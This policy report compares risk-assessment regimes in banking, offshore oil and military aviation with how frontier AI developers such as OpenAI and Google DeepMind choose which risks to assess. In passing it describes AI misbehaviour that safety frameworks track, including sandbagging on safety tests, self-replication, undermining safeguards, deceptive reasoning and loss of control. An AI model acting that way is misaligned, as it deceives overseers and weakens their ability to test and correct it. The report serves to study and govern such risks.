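In July 2026 the Commission fined another Chinese marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million for failures in both assessing and reducing risks. AliExpress had judged its moderation by a single number that didn't properly measure whether illegal products appeared or came back in a similar form, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk*. The Commission's tests found many such products still circulating. AliExpress also called its fine disproportionate. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, quotes the company's defence of a "sound risk management framework".

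The Commission has made similar accusations against social media companies:

- In February 2026 it found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scrolling could harm users' health. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*.
- In April it called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". Meta bars these children from Facebook and Instagram, but Engadget's *The EU thinks Meta isn't doing enough to protect children* (2026) quotes the Commission's evidence that roughly 10–12% of them use at least one of the two.
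- In December it found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risk of scam advertisements, including ones with AI-generated celebrities, as *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reported.

These three findings are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, concludes in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) that platforms can no longer rely on "opaque internal judgments". That fairly describes what the Commission wants, but it is less clear that platforms have changed how they search for risks.

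The 2026 reports show some signs of change. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Snapchat added the risks that children under 13 use the service and that criminals recruit minors there. The guidelines may have prompted these additions, but so may fear of a fine, because the Commission was also investigating Snapchat over criminal recruitment.

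Google added the risk that people form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Article 34 doesn't let a platform leave this risk out just because older models cause it too, though a developer might do so under the Code.

X was less thorough. While under investigation over sexual images generated by its chatbot Grok, it acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly described them as something people make elsewhere and bring to the platform.

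The independent audits have had mixed results. FTI Consulting, which audits Pornhub, rejected the company's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. So an auditor can evidently disagree with the company that pays it, but Pornhub hadn't changed its policy after the first negative rating. The Commission has since made its own preliminary finding against the site.

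Outsiders can learn less from the Commission's enforcement than they should. The Commission didn't publish its first decision under the DSA, which fined X €120 million for deceptive design and lack of transparency. A committee of the US House of Representatives released it instead (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X but the EU Is Afraid*, writes that the Commission feared publication would make companies less willing to cooperate. That concern deserves weight, but other companies can't easily learn what a good assessment looks like if they never see why a bad one failed.

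### Banks

Bank regulators separated prescribed risks from self-identified ones in 2004, long before the Code's drafters did. The division came from the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards. Under "Pillar 1", every bank must hold capital against unpaid loans, falls in the prices of assets it trades, and operational failures such as fraud. Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

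Under "Pillar 2", the bank must look for its other material risks, such as lending too much in one region or losing money when interest rates rise, and decide how much capital it needs overall. Its supervisor reviews the assessment and can require the bank to hold more capital.

Suppose Pillar 1 requires a bank to hold €8 billion. The bank judges that it needs another €0.5 billion to cover its heavy lending to property companies in one city, while its supervisor thinks it needs another €1.5 billion. The supervisor can set the total at €9.5 billion without forbidding the loans or proving that the bank broke a rule. The bank then has a reason to present better evidence, because capital is expensive.

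In its 2018 guide to these internal assessments, the European Central Bank says banks should identify their material risks before taking account of the measures that reduce them. A bank therefore can't leave a risk off its list because it believes the risk is under control. Under the same rule, AI developers couldn't omit a risk on the grounds that their safeguards would block it.

Research on American banks suggests that close supervision reduces risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks that weren't among the largest in their own districts. The closely watched banks had less risky loans, without growing more slowly. The study covers supervision in general, though, so it can't isolate the effect of reviewing a bank's own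 list of risks.

The result also depends on who reviews. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining some American banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares how they treated the same bank and finds that federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. If trained officials can differ this much over one bank when they have its accounts, officials will probably differ at least as much over a list of AI risks.

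Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is the best-known recent example of a review that didn't work. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When its own models showed that it had exceeded its limits for this risk, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the risk.

According to the Federal Reserve's own inquiry, supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as for similar banks. They had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk but acted too slowly. American supervisors don't set an individual Pillar 2 requirement for each bank the way European supervisors do, so the failure is better evidence about slow follow-up than about capital requirements.

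### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the operator's managers had taken a superficial attitude to major hazards. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the explosion and hadn't noticed how badly its work permit system was functioning.

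Cullen's 1990 report led the United Kingdom to require a safety case for every offshore installation. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a specific installation is safe enough for a specific use. The operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and reduce the risks until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. The installation can't operate until the regulator accepts the case.

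Cullen also wanted some fixed requirements for operators, such as a refuge where workers can survive a fire until they escape. He moved supervision from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator.

No British platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since, and serious oil and gas leaks have become much rarer. The safety case probably helped, but it's hard to say how much, because disasters of this size were already rare before 1988 and operators also changed their equipment and training after the accident. Leaks are more informative than disasters because there are many more of them.

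Accepting a safety case also doesn't guarantee that the operator will maintain the installation. The Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found widespread weaknesses in the upkeep of safety-critical equipment. Its inspectors had to go offshore and test the equipment, because rereading the safety cases would not have revealed these weaknesses.

### Nimrod: a safety case that missed the danger

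On 2 September 2006, a British military surveillance aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. This hazard had existed for decades, and engineers had an excellent opportunity to find it between 2001 and 2005, when the manufacturer, BAE Systems, worked with a Ministry of Defence team on a safety case for the whole fleet.

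Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who reviewed the disaster for the government, reported in 2009 that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. The people who produced it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork.

BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had yet shown them to be under control, and more than 30% "unclassified", meaning they had no risk rating. It presented the task to the ministry as complete and didn't disclose these figures. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards inadequately. QinetiQ, which the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, endorsed the work without having read BAE Systems' reports.

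The hazard log included a fire in the part of the aircraft where this one probably started, but the people responsible badly underestimated the danger. A regulator that only checked whether "fire" was on the list would have found nothing wrong. It could have learned much more by counting the hazards still open.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and he wanted the people who operate the equipment, rather than outside consultants, to write them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", because someone who sets out to prove that an aircraft is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't.

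### What went with better results

The regimes worked best where the checker had evidence that didn't come from the company. The Commission bought chargers and had them tested, and offshore inspectors tested equipment on the platforms. QinetiQ didn't read the documents it was supposed to check. Formal independence was of little use when checkers lacked the time, access or willingness to investigate.

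It also helped when the regulator could act before proving that a company had broken the law. A bank supervisor can demand more capital because it disagrees with the bank's judgement, and an offshore operator has to persuade the regulator before starting work. Under the DSA, a platform keeps operating while the Commission builds its case, which took 19 months for Temu's risk assessment alone.

Prescribed categories made it harder for companies to omit a subject, but they didn't produce careful work within each category. Temu had considered illegal products and the Nimrod engineers had considered fire, but in both cases the company failed to study how the harm could arise in its own product.

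These cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to establish which feature caused which result. Reports and inquiries also tend to follow failures, so they rarely cover companies that found and fixed an unlisted danger.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Banks have records of millions of loans, and offshore operators have decades of data on leaks, so they can use small, frequent failures to estimate the chance of rare, large ones. AI developers have incident reports too, but nobody knows how many failed attempts to misuse a model correspond to one successful biological attack. A record without disasters can also mislead. The Nimrod aircraft was unsafe despite 30 years of safe flights, so a year without a disaster is little evidence that a frontier model is safe.

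The other industries also have more settled ways of measuring risk. Laboratories will usually agree on whether a particular charger overheats, but teams that test the same AI model for hacking ability may get quite different results if one writes better instructions or gives the model better tools. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers didn't find out what the model can do. Banks have some of the same trouble, as Silicon Valley Bank's changes to its models showed, but a supervisor can at least compare a bank's forecasts with its later losses.

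Offshore inspectors and bank supervisors can also compare each company with many others they have examined, often over whole careers. Officials who supervise frontier AI have only a few developers to compare and a few years of experience, and many of the people who understand the models best work for those developers. Models also change faster than oil platforms, which may stand for decades. A developer could replace its best model more than once in the 19 months between the opening of the Temu case and the fine.

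AI is easier to check in one respect. A regulator with enough access and computing power could run a model through the same dangerous scenario thousands of times, then change one detail and run it again. It could also give the model to several independent teams at once. Engineers can't repeatedly set fire to an oil platform to see how the fire spreads, and the Nimrod's engineers couldn't crash aircraft to test their estimates. Tests on a model would still cover only the scenarios that somebody had thought of.

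## How do frontier developers decide which risks to assess?

Frontier developers were choosing which risks to assess before any law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in late 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. In a typical framework, the company names a few dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model crosses one.

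A developer sets thresholds only for the capabilities it names in its framework, so how it chooses those capabilities matters a lot. OpenAI has published its selection criteria, which lets outsiders check whether its choices meet them.

### OpenAI's five criteria

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) took effect in April of that year. OpenAI's staff decide which abilities to cover using internal research and, where they think it appropriate, feedback from academics, specialists, industry bodies and the US government. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, approves the description of how each harm could come about. Top management can overrule the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

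OpenAI makes an ability a "tracked category" if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- *Plausible*: someone can describe a chain of causes through which frontier AI leads to a severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the ability that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- *Severe*: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
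- *Net new*: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI's severity threshold is far higher than that of the US state laws, which start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But its "net new" test is in one way easier for a risk to meet than the EU's requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. OpenAI always compares a model with the world of 2021, while a developer applying the EU definition can compare its new model with last year's.

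The table applies the five criteria to a biological attack, which OpenAI tracks, and to three risks from earlier examples, which it doesn't. The answers for those three are a reasonable reading of the criteria, but OpenAI might dispute some of them.

| Risk | Plausible? | Measurable? | Severe? | Net new? | Instantaneous or irremediable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known biological weapon with a model's help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
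| Thousands of trading models sell at once | Yes | Partly, in a simulated market | Yes, if losses are large enough | Doubtful, because simpler trading software could already cause sudden falls | Yes |
| A model deceives millions of voters | Yes | Partly, in persuasion experiments | Doubtful, because a changed result isn't itself a death or an economic loss | Probably, at that cost | Arguable, because an election is hard to rerun |
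| Heavy chatbot use damages mental health | Yes | Partly, in studies of users | Possibly, if thousands are gravely harmed | Yes | Doubtful, because the harm is slow and often treatable |

The three untracked risks fail different criteria, and failing any one criterion is enough to exclude a risk. Five criteria that are each sensible can therefore together exclude many risks that deserve tracking. In a hypothetical case, if each criterion wrongly rejected 10% of the deserving risks and these errors were independent, only 0.9^5, or 59%, of those risks would meet all five.

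OpenAI wants a strict test for which risks to assess. It argues that this ensures the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. That is a fair reason to keep the list of risks short, as long as that other work is good.

### What difference does tracking make?

OpenAI sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each tracked category and measures every major new model against them. It won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficient safeguards in place. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

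These promises slowed OpenAI's work in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required its strictest security for all work on Astra and began using software to monitor every use of the model. A significant amount of work on Astra was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a security incident involving Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold.

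Even if Astra had turned out to be extraordinarily good at manipulating voters, the Preparedness Framework would not have required OpenAI to stop work on it.

Between tracking a risk and leaving it out, OpenAI has an intermediate option, the "research category". It uses this for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the five criteria. There are five:

- acting for long periods without human direction;
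- sandbagging, which means performing worse in safety tests than in real use;
- surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources without human help;
- undermining the safeguards placed on it;
- helping to create nuclear or radiological threats.

OpenAI promises to study how these abilities could cause harm, develop better tests for them, and publish summaries of the results where feasible. It also lists possible responses. For example, if a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI could assume its real ability is well above its test score. But research categories have no High or Critical thresholds, so they can't by themselves stop a release.

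### Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion?

OpenAI's first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In the second version, OpenAI kept tracking one part of autonomy, self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It moved the rest of autonomy, along with nuclear and radiological threats, to the research categories. OpenAI now deals with persuasion entirely outside the framework.

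The company gave several reasons. It already prohibits using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. It also thinks many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as labels that record where content came from. Finally, it wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

OpenAI didn't specify which criterion persuasion fails, but it referred to its definition of severe harm in the same sentence, which suggests the problem was severity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a different explanation in the LessWrong copy of his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He wrote that the only technical ground he could find was that the harm isn't "instantaneous or irremediable". Both explanations are possible, which is a problem because outsiders can't tell what evidence would lead OpenAI to track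 persuasion again.

OpenAI has dropped its commitment to test each new model for persuasive ability and to hold back any model whose persuasive ability made it too dangerous. It still bans and investigates some manipulation and disinformation, so Goldman and Kahn (2025) slightly overstated the change when they reported, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk".

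Mowshowitz objects to this. Under the old framework, a model rated High for persuasion would be roughly as persuasive as someone who could change a whole country, and he doesn't think OpenAI should be able to "pass the buck" on such a model. He argues that a company has to track a danger long before it becomes a problem, and he worries that OpenAI will act too late.

OpenAI's appeal to society-wide solutions has some merit, because a threshold at one company won't prevent a propaganda campaign if many companies' models can write persuasive messages. But the same reasoning applies to cyberattacks, which OpenAI tracks. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to relax its own safeguards somewhat, under strict conditions, but OpenAI still tracks the risk.

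It's also hard to see why self-improvement passes the test for severity if persuasion fails it. A model that speeds up AI research doesn't kill anyone directly. OpenAI worries that new dangers would appear faster than its staff could find and control them, which could eventually lead to catastrophe. Persuasion could also lead to catastrophe indirectly, for example if a manipulated government started a war. The argument about self-improvement is more convincing for an AI company, because losing control of its own research would undermine its protection against every other risk. But then OpenAI is judging which indirect harms to count, and the five criteria don't explain that judgement.

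### Is the 2025 version still in force?

In its August 2026 statement, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and needed to go beyond its current approach. It described changes to monitoring, security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), but didn't mention changing the criteria or the categories.

OpenAI was still using the framework in September, when it announced Astra's Critical rating and linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists an updated Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026, but no new Preparedness Framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. The April 2025 version was therefore probably still in force in early November. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards at each stage from research to public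 release.

### What the industry body recommends

OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing the five criteria in its test. Mowshowitz also traces the "instantaneous or irremediable" requirement to Meta, and he had criticised it when Meta proposed it.

Similar ideas appear in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of what the forum's members do. The forum is an industry body, and the members whose frameworks it surveyed were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It considers safety frameworks especially valuable for risks with four features:

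- the model makes the harm more likely or worse than existing tools such as search engines do;
- the harm could be severe and widespread, for example costing tens of billions of dollars;
- there is a credible path to the harm, even if it's unlikely;
- the harm could be instantaneous or irreversible, so that developers may have no time to react.

Four of OpenAI's criteria closely match these features, but the other, "measurable", is not on the forum's list. The forum also mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, while OpenAI requires hundreds of billions, so the forum could count a $50 billion harm as severe when OpenAI would not.

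According to the forum, members usually begin with preliminary research and expert consultations. They may start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model could help cause it, or start from something a model can do and ask how people might misuse it. They then study the most worrying paths to harm in more detail. Only "some" developers also look for unknown or emerging risks.

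By June 2025 the forum saw a consensus emerging on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyberattacks; and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways. Every member's framework covered at least two of them. Manipulation wasn't one of the three, but within a month the EU Code prescribed it as one of four risks.

The forum adds that governments around the world generally recognise the risks in these frameworks, while people's views of other AI risks may depend more on their culture. This is a good reason to include biological weapons but a weak one to leave out discrimination. The EU's lawmakers noted in the AI Act that international approaches had already recognised discrimination as a risk. But people disagree about how much discrimination is acceptable, which makes it hard to agree on a threshold.

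### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a model that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of conversations with the model and must be reasonably expected to result in additional harm "at severe scale".

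This definition would cover the voter example only if Google DeepMind counted an election as a high-stakes context and a changed result as severe harm. The company wouldn't also have to show that the harm was immediate or irreparable, at least as Flynn and colleagues define the term.

Flynn and colleagues explain that the new category builds on the company's research into how AI manipulates people and how to evaluate it. This suggests that the company added the risk partly because it had become better at measuring it. The EU had also made manipulation a prescribed risk two months earlier, which may have influenced the decision, though Flynn and colleagues don't mention it.

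Anthropic had left the same risk out of its commitments in May 2025. Within six months, one leading developer had removed this risk from its framework, another had declined to make commitments about it, and a third had added it. Their models were broadly similar, so the companies probably differ in how they choose which risks to assess.

Google DeepMind also expanded its work on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. The previous version of its safety framework had warning levels for when a model begins to reason deceptively. In the September 2025 version, the company added procedures for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, because such a model might also act without direction while helping to build other models. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind writes a detailed argument that it has made the risk manageable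 before launching the model publicly. For models with the most advanced research abilities, it also does this before using them widely inside the company.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists version 3.1, from April 2026, as the current version. In it the company introduced "tracked capability levels" in some areas, which are meant to reveal less extreme risks earlier. OpenAI uses a confusingly similar name, "tracked categories", for the areas that contain its gravest risks. In October 2026, Google DeepMind used both its old and its new levels to assess weapons risks in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

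*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier risk, welcomes the new levels but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. That criticism also applies to the manipulation category, which the company added and can remove in the next version.

The table shows how the categories have changed. Its last row is a separate document that OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties.

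| Developer and document | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy and control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta), late 2023 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Tracked | Model autonomy | Persuasion tracked |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; other autonomous abilities under research | Outside the framework |
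| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025; updated to 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Included | AI research and misalignment, merged into one area in 3.1 | Included |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | All four types listed; the tiers focus on biological and chemical threats | Included, with tiers | Loss of control, with partly exploratory tiers | Included, without tiers |

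### Should a risk have to be measurable?

A risk can be large even if nobody knows how to test for it. Suppose experts believe that one risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, and a good test for it exists. They believe a second risk has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing the same number, but nobody can test for it. Expected deaths are 10 a year from the first risk and 100 a year from the second. The estimate for the second risk will be less reliable, but that is a reason to study it more.

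The clearest real example is OpenAI's decision to stop tracking nuclear risks, for which it gave two kinds of reason. One was that building a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. This makes the risk less plausible. The other was that nobody can fully study the subject without access to classified information. This makes the risk harder to measure but no less severe, and OpenAI never disputed that a nuclear explosion would be catastrophic.

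The criterion can also become circular. Companies develop tests mainly for the risks they already track, so a risk left off the list for lack of a test may never get one. OpenAI's wording partly avoids this problem, because it only requires that the company be *able* to construct a test. But OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes tracked categories as areas where the company already has "mature evaluations". If staff apply that description, new risks will be much harder to add.

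Mowshowitz's broader objection is that the framework covers only dangers that someone has already named and can measure. A company that follows it perfectly could still be unprepared for a danger it hadn't thought of.

Developers reasonably reply that a threshold nobody can test is close to worthless. The Frontier Model Forum describes these frameworks as "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model can do a certain thing, the company must add safeguards or stop. Suppose OpenAI promised to halt development once a model became "too persuasive" but had no way of measuring persuasion. Under commercial pressure, its managers could always decide that the model wasn't too persuasive yet, and nobody could prove them wrong.

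OpenAI can also point to its research categories, which exist partly for risks that it can't yet measure rigorously. This is a reasonable answer for sandbagging and nuclear weapons, but not for persuasion, which OpenAI left out of the research categories too.

A threshold has to be measurable, but a company can assess a risk without one. It can write scenarios, ask experts for estimates, study incidents and add a wide safety margin. The EU Code already allows this for risks that companies identify themselves.

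Even in its tracked categories, OpenAI can't measure everything directly. For example, it uses tests of biological ability as indicators of chemical weapons ability. When it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had, even without direct evidence. This caution is sensible, but OpenAI applies it only to risks it already tracks, while uncertainty about how to measure a new risk counts against adding it.

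Developers would do better to use measurability to decide how to assess a risk, rather than whether to assess it. Every severe and plausible risk would be on the list. Those with good tests would have capability thresholds, and the others would need a written assessment, a safety margin and a plan for developing a test. The list would be longer and some of the assessments would be poor, but readers could see which risks the developer didn't yet know how to measure.

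### What has OpenAI published for the EU Code?

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators. It serves as the company's safety framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code. The company still bases its management of the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now has two lists of risks, one based on its own criteria and one based on the law.

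OpenAI's legal list contains only the four risks that the Code prescribes, and none that OpenAI identified itself. OpenAI says it has structured processes for identifying systemic risks. It describes them in nearly the same words as in the Preparedness Framework, but adds the European Commission to the bodies whose feedback it may use. It doesn't say which other risks it considered or why it rejected them.

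OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also makes the company less likely to add some risks to those it assesses, because the only numbers in the definition are California's thresholds for deaths and property damage. Staff who searched with those thresholds in mind would notice the risk of a power cut more readily than the risk of unfair hiring. The thresholds don't formally exclude any risks, since OpenAI states that its definition also includes systemic risks as the EU defines them.

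The Code put manipulation back on OpenAI's list. OpenAI defines it broadly, including election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes, so the definition covers the voter example. But the company has not published tiers for this risk, as it has for the other three. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It also believes that monitoring after release is often a better remedy than testing before release.

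This argument has some merit, because much of the harm from an influence campaign depends on who runs it, how many fake accounts they have and whom they target, and a laboratory test of the model can't measure any of that. A monitoring team can spot a network of suspicious accounts, but the accounts may already have deceived many voters by then. Google DeepMind had also defined a dangerous level of manipulation eight months earlier, so the subject isn't too new for a developer to try.

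If OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, it isn't meeting the Code's requirement of measurable tiers for prescribed risks. But the public document is only a summary, and the full version that the AI Office receives may include them.

OpenAI also names nuclear and radiological threats, as the Code requires, but it repeats its earlier reasons for not being able to study them fully, and the two higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. The law has evidently changed OpenAI's list of risks faster than its ability to measure them.

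Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also shows signs of European influence. In its first sentence, the company says it aims to address severe risks from frontier models' "high-impact capabilities", a term used in the AI Act. The areas it covers correspond closely to the Code's four risks. Its work on AI research and misalignment fits under loss of control, because the Code treats models that create or improve other AI systems as a possible source of that risk.

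Two companies' public documents can't show whether other signatories have identified additional risks. They also don't show whether OpenAI examined, say, the effects of heavy chatbot use and decided they weren't systemic, or never considered them. The AI Office should be able to find out from the Model Reports.

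## Which methods can find a risk that is on no list?

A developer that reports every risk it finds can still miss one by looking in the wrong places. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Other industries have several such methods, and safety researchers have begun to try them on AI. Some of the best evidence on how well these methods find risks comes from hospitals, where researchers have compared different teams' lists of risks with each other and with real accidents.

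### Reading the literature and incident reports

The easiest method is to search what other people have already written. Staff go through research papers, catalogues of AI risks and incident databases, and list every harm their model could plausibly cause. This finds only risks that someone has already described, but the company may not have considered some of them.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes this the first step of a procedure that borrows from aviation and nuclear power. A developer could drop a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and would have to document its reasons. This is much stricter than the EU Code, under which the developer judges whether a risk is systemic. For example, a developer that doubted the harm from heavy chatbot use could not drop that risk without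 scientific agreement.

Incident databases are a less reliable guide to what could go wrong. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many of them depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the most publicized events instead of the most probable or severe ones. They also can't contain events that have never happened, and Ziosi and colleagues list finding such events as one of the field's open problems.

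### Open-ended red-teaming

The open-ended testing that the Code requires starts from risks the developer has already identified. In open-ended red-teaming, by contrast, testers start without a list and report whatever surprises them. The developer then works out whether any of it could cause serious harm. Campos and colleagues suggest sorting the findings in several rounds and thoroughly reviewing only those that remain. In the early rounds, staff can draw a fishbone diagram, with the harm at the head and its possible causes along the bones.

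Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A developer might assess biological risk by what its model learned in training, then find that the model can also use knowledge a user gives it during a conversation. The harm is already known, but the developer has to revise its whole assessment because the route to it is new. The example illustrates what open-ended red-teaming can find, but it isn't evidence of how often red-teaming finds anything.

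Testers will probably miss harms that build up over months or across many users. Someone who spends a week probing a chatbot won't become dependent on it, and won't see thousands of copies of it selling shares at once.

Some testing that sounds open-ended is also limited to preset categories of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 10% for its internal open-ended red-teaming. The developer's testers looked for speculative risks, but only within categories such as harmful or biased outputs.

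### Asking experts

A developer can also bring together people who know different parts of a system and question them step by step. In the "structured what-if technique", a facilitator goes through each step of the work and asks what would happen if that step went wrong. In "failure mode and effects analysis", the group lists the ways each step could fail and scores how likely and how serious each failure is. Both methods produce a ranked list of risks.

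In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) tested the two techniques on a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They formed two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The groups worked on the same day with the same facilitators and diagram of the service. One group spent two hours on what-if questions, and the other spent six hours on a version of failure analysis.

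The what-if group found 61 risks and the failure analysis group found 72. Only 17 of the 61 fully matched a risk on the other list, and another 11 partly matched one. The groups agreed no better about the most serious risks. Of the 12 risks that the failure analysis group rated most serious and wanted to analyse further, the what-if group had found none in full and five in part.

Both groups also largely missed poor communication with family doctors and other services, which earlier investigations had identified as a key problem. The diagram covered only the steps that the service itself controlled, so nothing prompted either group to look further. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake if its diagram ends where a customer takes over the model. Its experts may then never discuss what happens when the customer uses the model in a hiring tool, for example.

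*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared experts' predictions with reported incidents. Two hospital teams had listed what could go wrong when staff used two antibiotics. In three years of incident reports, the researchers found 22 relevant incidents, 13 of them of a kind the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine involved doses that patients never received. This was the most common type of incident in the reports, and neither team had listed it.

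The researchers also sent the results to 56 colleagues who hadn't taken part. Only three replied, but one of them noticed that the teams had left out important failures, such as not checking for allergies. Asking outsiders to read the list takes very little effort, so a developer should do it even if most of them don't reply.

These studies are small, and the participants in the London workshops had never used the techniques before. But they had much more experience of their own work than AI experts have of what frontier models do in the world, so there is little reason to expect the experts' lists to be more complete.

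### Modelling the path from hazard to harm

In risk modelling, analysts start with a hazard or harm that somebody has already named and work out the steps that link hazard to harm. With a fault tree, they work backwards from an outcome, such as a hospital losing its computers, to everything that could have caused it. With an event tree, they work forwards from a first event to what would follow if each safeguard worked or failed.

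Suppose 100 criminals try to use a model for cyberattacks. A filter stops 90 of them, and staff who monitor the model catch half of the rest, so five get through. The analysts must then ask what those five could do, which may lead them to a harm they hadn't considered. Campos and colleagues recommend using both kinds of tree, as nuclear engineers do, and focusing on the most severe and probable paths.

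Trees work less well when no specific part fails. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against them because analysts use them to trace harm back to a failed part and a clear triggering event. If people lose control of an AI system gradually, there may be no such event. The steps are also hard to quantify because there has never been a catastrophic loss of control to provide data.

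Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues more broadly that fault trees and similar tools rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete for systems full of computers. She developed the theory behind a rival method, so she isn't neutral, but her criticism fits AI well.

### How STPA works

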